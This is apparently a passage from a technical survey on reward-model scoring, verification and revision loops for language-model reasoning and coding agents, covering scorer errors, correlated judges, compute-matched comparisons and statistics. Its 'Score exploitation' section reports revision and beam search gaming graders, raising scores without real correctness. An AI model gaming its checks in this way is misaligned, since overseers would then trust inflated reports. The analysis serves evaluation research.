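Requiring several passes in a row gives some protection against scorer mistakes. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang's 2025 system for olympiad proofs accepts a solution after five consecutive passes and stops after ten consecutive failures. Liu and colleagues analysed a version without the limit on failures. If the verifier passes a wrong solution with probability $\alpha$, and its checks are independent, that solution passes all five with probability $\alpha^5$. When $\alpha^5$ is at least as large as the chance that a revision corrects the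 solution, no more than half of the runs that start wrong can end right. A verifier that passes 80% of wrong solutions on each check passes 33% of them five times in a row, so on a hard problem the model would rarely correct the solution before the system accepted a wrong one.

Liu and colleagues tried the full rule on nine contest problems that their 8B model had failed even with a majority vote over 128 answers. It solved two. Then, instead of using the verdicts to decide when to stop, they ran 64 separate loops per problem for a fixed number of rounds and took a majority vote over the answers from the last ten rounds. This solved five. The full rule had failed on some problems by stopping too early and on another by accepting a wrong answer. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right one can win the vote even if only a minority of the loops reach it. The method used roughly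 ten million tokens on one of the problems, and it can't be applied directly to proofs, which have no short final answer to count.

### Judges that share blind spots

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Iyengar examined verdicts from eight language model judges on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges marked the answer correct.

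A majority vote strengthens whatever most judges already believe. If a wrong answer has a 75% chance of convincing each judge, a majority of nine will accept it 95% of the time. If the chance is 25%, they will accept it only 5% of the time. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of $k$ judgments accepts. More judgments lower the ceiling when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

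that is, when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

On MATH-500, going from one judgment to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. These are increases by factors of 1.05 and 1.03, so the condition holds on average. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems, but its mean hardly changed, and success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, the eight extra judgments reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four attempts and by 4.8 points with 64. A developer can check the condition on a few hundred labelled answers before adding more judgments.

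Requiring every judge to agree is stricter than a majority vote, but it can also fail when judges make the same errors. In the example with a 69% ceiling, requiring three independent positive judgments accepts 73% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, which raises the ceiling to over 99%. If every judge accepts the same wrong answers, the false acceptance rate stays at 10%. The extra checks then only reject more correct answers, and the ceiling drops to 65%.

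Wrong answers from stronger writers can also be harder to catch. On the coding test HumanEval, Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from the 70B Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the 8B one. The difference disappeared after he reset the threshold for each writer so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The acceptance threshold therefore needs to be reset when the writer changes.

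### Score exploitation

The scorer would make the errors described so far on any set of answers. Selecting or revising for a high score adds another problem because it favours answers whose scores are too high. The score can then rise while true quality stays the same or falls.

Snell and colleagues saw this in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those whose latest step scores highest. They divided MATH problems into five levels of difficulty for PaLM 2 and tried budgets from 4 to 256 solutions. On the two easiest levels, accuracy fell as the budget for beam search grew, but it did not fall for best-of-N with the same process reward model. On the next two levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest level neither method made much progress.

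A scorer can do harm on easy problems, even though it is most often right there. When nearly all the candidates are correct, the differences between their scores mostly reflect something else, such as length or style. Beam search selects for these features at every step, up to 40 times per solution, while best-of-N selects only once. Some of the resulting solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. On harder problems, more of the differences in score reflect real errors, so selecting at every step helps.

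Revision creates a similar pressure, because the writer keeps changing an answer until the objections stop. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the outcome in proof writing a "cognitive well". It reports an earlier evaluation of Huang and Yang's system on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench. For 28 of them, the system produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times. The benchmark's grader, which had a reference solution, marked most of these proofs as completely wrong.

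Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the grading prompt. One accepted text proved two partial results and stated that the final step was missing. A grader could pass such a text by checking whether each claim has a proof but not whether the text answers the question. In a single run of their own, they found only this one false acceptance, but they checked with an automatic grader that misses some.

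A rising pass rate can hide the problem. If the true accuracy is $Q$ and the acceptance rates are constant, the share of answers that pass is

$$A = a_w + (a_c-a_w)\,Q$$

which must fall when $Q$ falls, provided the scorer is better than chance. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) reports loops in which the pass rate kept rising after true accuracy had begun to fall. The acceptance rates must therefore have changed, most likely because wrong revisions passed more easily than wrong drafts. In some of these loops, a round spoiled close to 94% of the correct answers. Even with a repair rate of 24%, the accuracy of such a loop would settle at about 20%.

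### Remedies

#### Using a separate scorer for selection

Using a second reward model for selection, as MAgICoRe does, is a sensible precaution, but the published tests did not isolate its effect. Iyengar's results with judges suggest that the benefit depends on how much the two models' errors differ. Two scorers trained on similar data may well give the same wrong answer a high score.

#### Starting from a fresh context

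Dang and colleagues suspected that a plausible but wrong proof misleads the grader that reads it. Their program therefore extracts from a stalled proof the unproved claims it depends on. It gives each claim to a new copy of the model as a separate problem, and the claim's negation to another copy. If one copy proves the negation, the writer learns that the approach can't work. In every later round, one of the four writers also starts again from the question alone.

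With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full method scored 55% on the 30 advanced problems. Without extracting claims, it scored 34.3%, even though it could use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full method used on its hardest problem. On one problem, the reduced version stalled after its grader gave 6 of 7 points to a completely wrong proof. The full version made no progress for the first 60% of its run, then accumulated proved claims and reached a perfect score. This is good evidence for the combination, but the comparison removed the separate claims, the new contexts and the stored results all at once.

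#### Making acceptance stricter

The same program accepts a proof only after three perfect grades, and its grader looks for reasons to reject. On 1,000 graded solutions, Dang and colleagues compared this grader with two more lenient ones. The ceilings in the last column apply the formula above to a single grade, with a writer that is right 20% of the time:

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Ceiling |
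|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17.2% | 26.1% | 52% |
| Strict, with three earlier attempts to compare | 26.9% | 8.8% | 46% |
| Benchmark's grader, with reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 43% |

The strict grader matched the exact human marks least often, but it worked better in the loop than the version that could see earlier attempts. So accuracy at marking finished proofs is a poor way to choose a grader for a loop. Dang and colleagues also limited the grader's feedback to a short list of mistakes, some worded as questions, to give the writer less to exploit. They did not test the effect of this limit separately.

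#### Retraining the scorer

Snell and colleagues' first process reward model could be exploited by best-of-N. The one they retrained on PaLM 2's own continuations withstood best-of-N, but beam search could still exploit it on easy problems. Retraining on the generating model's own output therefore kept the scorer reliable under more selection, but only up to a limit.

#### Stopping early

Wang and colleagues turned the repeated-round model into a stopping rule. A small network predicts the writer's chance of answering the question correctly. If that chance is at least $R/(R+D)$ plus a safety margin, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise it generates revisions, updating the estimate with a process reward model's score after each one, until the estimate is high enough. They also tried to predict $R$ and $D$ for each question, but the predictions were too unstable, so the program uses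 each dataset's average values.

They tested versions without one or both parts of the rule, using a 7B reasoning model and up to eight rounds:

| Test | Full rule | Tokens | Neither part | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.0% | 17,114 | 91.2% | 21,396 |
| GSM8K | 93.9% | 4,238 | 88.4% | 4,792 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 41,192 | 56.7% | 78,432 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 51,991 | 40.0% | 86,568 |
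| AMC 2023 | 92.5% | 16,220 | 87.5% | 36,780 |

Removing only one of the two parts left accuracy unchanged on all five tests, so choosing not to start revising and choosing when to stop seem to prevent the same damage. Each AIME figure is based on 30 problems, and the paper reports 70.0% on AIME 2024 in its main results for what appears to be the same setup.

The confidence threshold for stopping also determines how many tokens are used. With up to 64 rounds on MATH-500, a threshold of 0.93 gave 94.2% accuracy with about 41,000 tokens per problem. Raising it to 0.98 increased accuracy by 1.4 points but used almost four times as many tokens. The best threshold ranged from 0.92 on AIME 2025 to 0.98 on MATH-500, and Wang and colleagues found these values using the test problems. A developer would have to choose the threshold on separate pilot data with known correct answers, because the scorer's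 confidence will also be high when revisions have raised the score without making the answer correct.

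## Comparing revision with sampling at equal cost

If accuracy rises from 70% before revision to 73% afterwards, the gain may come from the second attempt rather than the feedback, because a second attempt can turn a wrong answer into a right one even without feedback.

In the example used for the break-even formula, the trigger flagged 240 wrong drafts and 105 correct ones out of 1,000. Revision repaired 72 and spoiled 42, a net gain of 30. Suppose the program had instead discarded every flagged draft and asked the writer to answer again from the question alone. If the new answers were right for 35% of the problems with a wrong draft and 75% of those with a correct one, they would have repaired 84 and spoiled 26, a net gain of 58. The scorer would still have helped by choosing which problems to retry, but showing the writer its old draft would have resulted in 28 fewer correct answers.

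### Controls

Each of these controls removes part of the loop. For a fair test, it should also use as much computation as the loop does.

| Control | What it removes | What a better result from the loop would show |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Scorer, draft and feedback | The whole loop is worth its cost |
| Best-of-N with the same scorer | Draft and feedback | Revising adds something to selecting |
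| A fresh answer after each flag | Draft and feedback, but not the trigger | Seeing the draft helps |
| Revision with an empty or random flag | Only the information in the feedback | The scorer's diagnosis helps |

Some experiments in earlier sections had such controls. Tyen and colleagues restarted from random locations, and Wu and Raghunathan compared written feedback with a message saying only that the solution appeared to be incorrect.

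Best-of-N is a weak baseline if its scorer is weak. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied several selection methods to the same five answers per question from a 7B Qwen2.5 model. Average accuracy across five mathematics tests was 49.7% with majority voting, 46.1% with Math-Shepherd as the scorer, and 53.0% with a newer Qwen process reward model. A correction loop could therefore beat best-of-5 with Math-Shepherd and still lose to majority voting.

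Qi and colleagues also trained a 3B model to read all five answers and write a final one, and it reached 56.1%. This resembles a global revision with five drafts as input, so sampling and rewriting can work well together. A 7B model not trained for this task reached only 43.8%.

A revision loop without a reward model also needs a matching control. *CoRefine* includes a comparison with DeepConf, which uses the writing model's confidence to filter a set of samples rather than to decide when to revise. On the HMMT contest, DeepConf improved on a vote over 20 samples by much less than CoRefine did, while using about twice as many tokens. This suggests that the revisions contributed something beyond the confidence signal, at least on those 30 problems.

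### Counting the computation

For each token that a model reads or writes, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The usual estimate for one call is therefore

$$C \approx 2P\,(T_{\text{in}}+T_{\text{out}})$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Refining Over Resampling*.

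The next table applies it to a writer and a scorer with 8 billion parameters each. The question has 200 tokens, an answer has 800, and the feedback has 100.

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Trillion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the draft | 200 | 800 | 16.0 |
| Score the draft | 1,000 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Write the revision | 1,100 | 800 | 30.4 |
| Score the revision | 1,000 | 0 | 16.0 |
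| Total | 3,300 | 1,600 | 78.4 |

A plain sample takes 16 trillion operations and a scored one takes 32 trillion. One round of correction takes as much computation as 4.9 plain samples for majority voting, or about 2.5 scored samples for best-of-N. Comparing the corrected answer with the single draft ignores the extra computation.

The scorer makes up a large part of the total. With a 1B scorer, the loop would take only 50.4 trillion operations, equivalent to 3.2 plain samples. With an 8B scorer that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, it would take 142.4 trillion, equivalent to 8.9 samples.

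These figures are for a draft that the trigger flags. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the trigger flags 34.5%, so the average compute per problem is 32 + 0.345 × 46.4, or 48 trillion operations. The fair comparison is therefore with a vote over an average of three samples. The vote should also be able to stop early on easy problems, since StepCo's published token saving may have come mostly from stopping early.

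The formula can be wrong in both directions. A server can often reuse its work on text that it has already processed, which makes a revision cheaper if its prompt begins with the same question and draft. Sampling benefits as well, because all the samples share the question. For long texts, the formula underestimates the cost, because it leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, include it:

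$$C(L) \approx 2PL + 2\,n\,d\,L^2$$

Here $L$ is the total number of tokens, $n$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width of the attention. For a 7B Qwen2.5-Math model, with 28 layers and a width of 3,584, attention accounts for less than 3% of the compute at 1,700 tokens and would account for about 31% at 32,000 tokens.

Researchers often match methods on something easier to count than operations. GLoRe's comparison with best-of-three matched the number of answers, and the test of self-trained verification matched the number of attempts. *BiVerify* (2026) gives most of its methods the same first answer and at most three rounds. The shared answer keeps one method from starting with a better draft, but the same number of rounds can require different amounts of computation, since a round can consist of one short call or several long ones.

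The method in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reached 72.4% accuracy with about 89,000 tokens per problem. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, reached 61.8% with about 36,000. Equal numbers of rounds don't mean equal computation, so the paper also includes a comparison at equal token budgets.

### Delay and price

Providers usually charge more for written tokens than for read ones. Suppose reading a token costs one unit and writing one costs five, for both the writer and the scorer. A plain sample then costs 200 + 5 × 800 = 4,200 units, and the loop costs 3,300 + 5 × 1,600 = 11,300. The loop therefore costs as much as 2.7 samples, although it uses as much computation as 4.9. Revision looks better by price because much of its extra work is reading.

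Delay depends on how many answers the hardware can produce at once. A model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write one token after another, so writing usually takes most of the time. The loop writes 1,600 tokens in sequence. Five samples of 800 tokens each, written in parallel, take about as long as one, so sampling is about twice as fast. If the machine can run only one sample at a time, 4.9 samples require 3,920 tokens in sequence, and the loop is about two and a half times as fast.

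### Sequential and parallel answers in Snell and colleagues

Snell and colleagues used their revision-trained PaLM 2 model to compare revision with independent sampling on 500 MATH problems. The model produced either $N$ answers in a chain, each with earlier answers in the prompt, or $N$ independent answers. A verifier or a vote then chose one answer from each set. The chain did slightly better with both selection methods.

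They also split the same number of answers among several chains, and used the verifier to pick the best answer in each chain and then the best across chains. To see how the ideal split depended on difficulty, they drew 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five groups by the share of answers that were correct. With a budget of 128 answers, a single long chain was best for the easiest problems, while harder ones needed a mix of chains and independent attempts. This makes sense if early answers to easy problems are nearly right and need only small changes, while hard problems may need a different approach.

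For each level of difficulty, the researchers chose the best division between revision and sampling on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. This adaptive strategy could beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the answers, for instance 64 instead of 256. It also worked when they estimated difficulty from the verifier's average score instead of from the true answers.

The saving leaves out two sources of computation. Estimating the difficulty of one problem took 2,048 answers, eight times the larger budget in that comparison. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a real system could use some of the same samples to answer the question. They also counted answers rather than tokens, although each revision could have up to four earlier answers in its prompt. With the token lengths from the example above, a revision with four earlier answers takes 4.2 times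 as much computation as a fresh sample, and one chain of 64 answers takes as much as 261 fresh samples. The actual figure depends on the lengths of the answers and chains, but a fourfold saving in answers could disappear when measured in operations.

Another way to spend the computation is on a larger model. Snell and colleagues compared a smaller model using their adaptive strategy with one about 14 times as large that answered only once, and they included training computation in the budget. The smaller model generally did better on easier problems, or when it would produce few tokens over its lifetime compared with the number used to train it. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better.

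### Refining Over Resampling

*Refining Over Resampling*, from August 2026, uses no reward model, but its experiments illustrate what to check in any paper on correction. The method starts with eight independent drafts. In each of four rounds, the model continues or rewrites every draft, criticises the result and corrects it. A majority vote over the eight final versions gives the answer. This takes 8 + 4 × 3 × 8 = 104 model calls per problem.

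The main comparisons are with a vote over eight samples, and with best-of-8 using a separate reward model. The percentages of correct answers include:

| Model and test | One answer | Vote of 8 | Best-of-8 | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 67.5 |
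| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 35.0 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 26.2 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 58.0 |

Bilal and colleagues state that they matched the number of starting samples rather than the total computation. They report how many more operations refinement used than each baseline. If a vote over eight answers takes eight times as much computation as a single answer, these differences imply that refinement used about 6 times as much computation as the vote with the 7B model and 34 times as much with the 1.5B model. Matching the computation would have required votes over roughly 48 answers for the 7B model and 270 for the 1.5B model.

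They also divide the accuracy gain by the extra computation, which gives about 17 points per thousand trillion additional operations for the 1.5B model. They note that this isn't an equal-budget comparison either, because it doesn't show how much accuracy extra votes would have gained with the same computation.

The smallest tests are too small to rank the methods. On AIME 2025, for example, the 7B model's 3.3-point lead over best-of-8 amounts to one question. On AMC, most of the published percentages are multiples of 2.5, which fits a test of 40 questions. But the paper also reports 20.5% and 21.05%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 40 can produce. These may come from typing errors or missing questions.

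The largest gain, from 29.4% to 58.0% with the 1.5B model, may have little to do with finding errors. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique, the model still reached 55.6%. Removing it also cut the number of calls from 104 to 72, so even the remaining 2.4 points could come from extra computation. The baseline also looks low. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 150 questions from the same test and measured 44% for one sample and 56% for a vote of 16. The two papers may have used different model versions or prompts, but many first answers in the August experiment may also have failed because the program couldn't read them. In that case, any rewriting in the right format would have helped.

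In the paper's published example of a successful correction, the model's answer to an angle problem was the correct 28° both before and after every correction. The critique that supposedly fixed the solution proposed the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle −34°.

### The same question with equal budgets

*Adaptive Replay Refinement*, published in October 2026 by largely the same team, compared methods under the same limit on operations per question, including those for reading prompts and for unfinished answers. Its method, ARR, starts with four drafts and has the model revise each at temperature 0 until a revision is identical to its input. Further rounds would then change nothing, so the program keeps that answer as a vote and starts a new draft in its place.

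The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with those from August. The budgets of 200 and 800 are in trillions of operations:

| Test | ARR, 800 | Voting, 800 | Voting, 200 | August refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 81.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 72.0 | 71.0 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.0 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 49.9 | 46.4 | 47.2 |

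Voting matched ARR on three tests and beat it on the other two. Even with a budget of 200, voting scored higher on four of the five tests than the August method, which used more than 3,000 trillion operations per problem on average. The papers may have used different prompts and ways of reading answers, and the AIME scores in these two columns differ by less than one question.

Voting had far more votes to count than ARR, with about 93 per question against about 15 on MATH500 with the larger budget. Revision in ARR repaired more answers than it damaged (663 against 357, over all questions and repeated runs), but most of ARR's gain came from its new drafts. Revising the initial drafts added at most 2.5 points, while the drafts that replaced finished ones added 3 to 6.

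The balance of repairs and damage also predicted which method scored higher. Where repairs exceeded damage by more than 0.25% of all revisions, ARR beat voting by an average of 1.3 points. Where damage exceeded repairs, voting beat ARR by an average of 8.7 points, and by up to 20.4 on a set of logic and spatial puzzles. Measuring repair and damage rates in a pilot therefore gives a developer some evidence of which method will score higher at equal cost.

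In two settings with Google's Gemma 4, ARR beat voting by 7.0 and 14.5 points because revision fixed the answer format. The final answer was in the required box in only 37 to 41% of the original samples, compared with 98 to 100% after revision. A better prompt or answer parser could have given voting much of the same benefit.

ARR was faster than voting at equal computation. On a subset of MATH500, both answered 90% of questions correctly, but ARR took a median of 78.5 seconds per question and voting took 176.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Voting had to produce many of its samples one after another, while ARR could read and check copied text in blocks. When Bilal and colleagues instead limited how many model passes could run in sequence, voting reached the same accuracy on MATH500 with less than half the computation. Voting would gain a further advantage on a machine that can run more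 samples at once.

Revision has an advantage when most samples share a mistake but contain the reasoning needed to correct it. One problem asked what kind of curve $(x/2-3)^2+y^2=10$ describes. It is an ellipse, but "circle" won the vote among samples 34 to 27. In ARR, one draft derived the ellipse correctly but still answered "circle". A revision kept the draft's first 602 tokens and changed the conclusion, and "ellipse" won the final vote 13 to 5.

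### Tests that favour sampling

#### Seven methods at their own token cost

Mirzaei compared seven methods with majority voting at equal token counts, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. He sampled 16 independent answers to each question and estimated voting accuracy for 1 to 16 samples by repeatedly drawing subsets of them. He then measured how many tokens each method used and found the voting accuracy at the same token count.

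No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method was reliably worse. With the 7B model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below voting on GSM8K and 6.3 points below on MATH-500. Counting only written tokens favoured the methods that reread earlier answers, so counting all tokens would probably have widened the gap. None of these methods used a trained scorer, so the results are evidence against unaided review but not against score-guided correction in general.

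In another experiment, Mirzaei had the model choose the best of eight answers and compared its choices with a simple vote over the same eight. On MATH-500, voting beat the model's own choices by 11.3 points with the 1.5B model, 17.3 with the 3B model and only 1.3 with the 7B model. The 7B model mostly chose the majority answer. When its choice differed from the majority answer and one of the two was right, it was more often the majority answer.

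Reflexion has the model judge its answer and try again if it judges the answer incorrect. The 1.5B model judged all its answers correct, so it never retried and produced only one answer per question. Its GSM8K score of 74.0% was one of the better results, 3.9 points above voting with the same small amount of compute. When Mirzaei forced three rounds of reflection, the score was 71.3%, 5 points below voting at the new level of compute. A paper that reported only the first score could have credited it to reflection.

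#### Why chains can lose

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared chains of up to eight answers with the same number of independent answers, using models that included Qwen3, versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Independent answers did better on AIME 2025, where majority voting selected the final answer, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where tests selected it.

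Two prompts were used to request another answer. One instructed the model to find problems in its previous response and use them to improve the answer, and the other was just "Please re-answer." The short prompt, which serves as a control with uninformative feedback, did better on AIME and about equally well on the programming problems.

Gu and colleagues then tested three explanations for the weakness of chains:

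- Chains might lose because the program normally returns their last answer. Selecting from the whole chain narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and with a perfect selector the gap remained or grew. The chains therefore produced a correct answer less often in the first place.
- The longer prompts might distract the model. But when the researchers put 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.2%, compared with 62.2% without it.
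- Seeing an earlier answer might discourage new ideas. Answers within a chain were more alike than independent ones, and the models reasoned for much less time once an answer was in view. In one chain, the model gave the same wrong total, 147, twice in a row, with almost the same argument.

The last explanation fits the evidence best. Specific feedback doesn't always solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, even though a failing test kept reporting the error.

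Because their reasoning was shorter, the revision chains probably used fewer generated tokens than the same number of independent samples, so a comparison at equal token counts might allow them more rounds. For some of the models, though, extra rounds had already stopped helping much.

Snell and colleagues got different results, but they had trained their writer model to revise, while Gu and colleagues only prompted theirs. In the tests of self-trained verification, training the writer model only on first attempts also shifted the results in favour of best-of-N.

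### How many questions a comparison needs

If a method answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy on 30 AIME questions, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±18 points. At 80% accuracy on the 500 questions of MATH500, the interval is ±3.5 points.

Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise than testing each on different questions, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. The standard error of the difference in questions solved is roughly the square root of the number of questions that exactly one method solves, the same calculation as for repaired and spoiled drafts in a pilot.

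If revision solves three AIME questions that voting misses, and voting solves one that revision misses, revision leads by 6.7 points. But two equally good methods that disagreed on four questions would split them at least this unevenly 63% of the time. On 500 questions, a split of 30 to 15 gives a lead of 3 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.6. If the two methods disagree on 10% of questions, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 860 questions.

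With 150 questions, Mirzaei could typically detect differences of 5 or 6 points. With many comparisons, some will also look significant by chance. Ten of his results remained significant when he corrected for the number of methods within each combination of model and test, but only two did when he corrected for all 36 comparisons.

Results also vary between runs. In the October experiments, first-run accuracy differed from the average over several runs by up to 5.5 points. The first run and the average agreed on whether ARR or voting was ahead in only 71% of settings, although most disagreements involved an exact tie. Averaging over runs reduces this noise, but running 30 questions ten times is less informative than running 300 different questions.

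Token limits can also change a ranking. Mirzaei's limit of 1,024 tokens cut off many MATH-500 answers, which hurt single attempts more than votes. Across all the questions, letting the 7B model choose among eight answers scored 2.4 points lower than equal-cost voting. On the 109 questions for which every method produced a readable answer, it scored 2.7 points higher. Those questions are probably easier than the rest, so neither figure is clearly the right one.

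### A reporting checklist

A paper on score-guided correction should report:

- the accuracy of the first drafts, and the numbers of answers that revision repaired and spoiled;
- how often the trigger fired on wrong drafts and on correct ones;
- the tokens read and written per problem by each model, including scoring, rejected revisions and any estimate of difficulty;
- accuracy curves for majority voting and for best-of-N with the same scorer, extending at least to the loop's average cost, since a scorer's false acceptances can make best-of-N level off;
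- a version of the baseline that can stop early, if the loop can;
- results for fresh answers after a flag, and for revisions with uninformative feedback;
- the running time, and how many answers the hardware produced at once;
- the share of answers that were cut off or unreadable under each method;
- the number of questions and runs, with an interval for the paired difference and a correction for multiple comparisons;
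- which problems the researchers used to choose thresholds, prompts and the number of rounds;
- the full outputs, so that others can check the answers and recalculate the costs.

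## Correcting software agents and open-ended text

A mathematics problem usually has one final answer that a program can check, whereas a bug fix or an essay has many acceptable versions. An essay can also be accurate but badly organised. These differences make it harder to label training data for a scorer and to count how many drafts a revision repaired or spoiled.

Unlike the steps of a written draft, some of a software agent's actions can't be undone. An agent can restore a saved file, but it can't unsend an email. Mistakes also tend to show up late, so an agent that chooses the wrong file in its fifth action may not see a failing test until its sixtieth.

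A program can use a score at three points in an agent's run:

| Timing | Possible response | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Choose among proposed actions, or advise the agent | A scorer that can judge an unfinished run |
| After an action | Warn the agent, or undo the action | For undoing, a state that the program can restore |
| After the whole run | Restart, or choose among several runs | A fresh copy of the environment for each run |

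### SWE-TRACE: scoring actions before they happen

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, trained coding agents and a scorer that helps them choose each action. Before a run starts, a language model writes a rubric for the issue that the agent has to fix. The rubric names the files and functions that probably matter, the kind of change to expect, signs of orderly work and a reasonable number of steps. Criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the score for a run is

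$$s = \sum_k w_k\,q_k$$

where $q_k$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the run meets the criterion. For a fault in a date parser, an invented rubric might give 0.5 for editing the parser, 0.3 for leaving its interface unchanged and 0.2 for not repeating the same tests without a new edit. A run that fully meets the first two criteria and half meets the third scores 0.9.

The rubric writer learned from rubrics produced by another model, MiniMax 2.5. The scorer learned from pairs of finished runs. In some pairs, one run passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both runs looked plausible, and MiniMax 2.5 chose the better one using the rubric.

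At inference time, the agent proposes several next actions, and the scorer rates each one together with the run so far. The agent then takes the best-rated action, or one of the best few. It never revises an action it has already taken, so SWE-TRACE selects steps and doesn't correct them. The scorer is trained on finished runs but has to rate unfinished ones, and Han and colleagues did not separately measure its accuracy on unfinished runs.

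They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked:

| Agent and method | Issues resolved | Minutes per issue | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, single run | 38.9% | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4B, parallel runs | 40.2% | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4B, scored actions | 40.7% | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30B, single run | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30B, parallel runs | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
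| 30B, scored actions | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

The 30B agent's lead over parallel runs is only six or seven issues, which could be chance. The 43% saving in time is clearer. If proposing or scoring an action takes one second and executing it takes ten, five complete runs of 70 actions would take 5 × 70 × 11, or 3,850 seconds of machine time. One run that chooses each action from five proposals would take 70 × (5 + 5 + 10), or 1,400 seconds, because it executes only one of the five.

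Han and colleagues state that the rubric writer doesn't have the answer, but its inputs include a test suite. If that suite included the benchmark's hidden tests, the rubric could still reveal where the fault is, so the contents of the suite need checking.

### Written advice for coding agents

A scorer can also send the agent feedback. *When Agents Go Astray* (2025) applied process reward models to coding agents in this way, with a system called SWE-PRM. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by the same first author with a different team, borrowed SWE-PRM's idea of fixed error categories and trained small critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

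Every five or ten actions, the critic reads the run and checks it for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command. It gives one or two sentences of general advice for each error it finds, without code or commands. After action 100 of a possible 150, the program reminds the agent to submit its work. The critics first learned to imitate feedback from Claude Opus 4.6. In a second stage, the 4B critic wrote ten pieces of feedback at each point, and training moved it towards the one a judge model rated best and away from the one rated worst.

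The next table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each agent resolved, and the share of runs in which it submitted a fix at all:

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Submitted, no critic | Submitted, trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 92.6 | 99.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 58.4 | 99.6 |
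| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 36.0 | 79.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

Some of the gain comes from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a fix in barely a third of its runs without a critic, so a reminder alone might have helped it a lot. Getting agents to finish can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which nearly always submitted something and did worse with an untrained critic. The figures are slightly biased in the critics' favour, because Gandhi and colleagues report the better of the two feedback intervals for each combination.

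With the 8B critic, Qwen3-Next-80B needed fewer actions, so the cost per issue fell from 8 cents to 3 while the share of resolved issues rose to 25.2%. The usual objection about cost doesn't apply to this agent, because 3 cents wouldn't have paid for one unguided run. For agents that don't become cheaper, the main results include no comparison with several unguided runs at the same cost.

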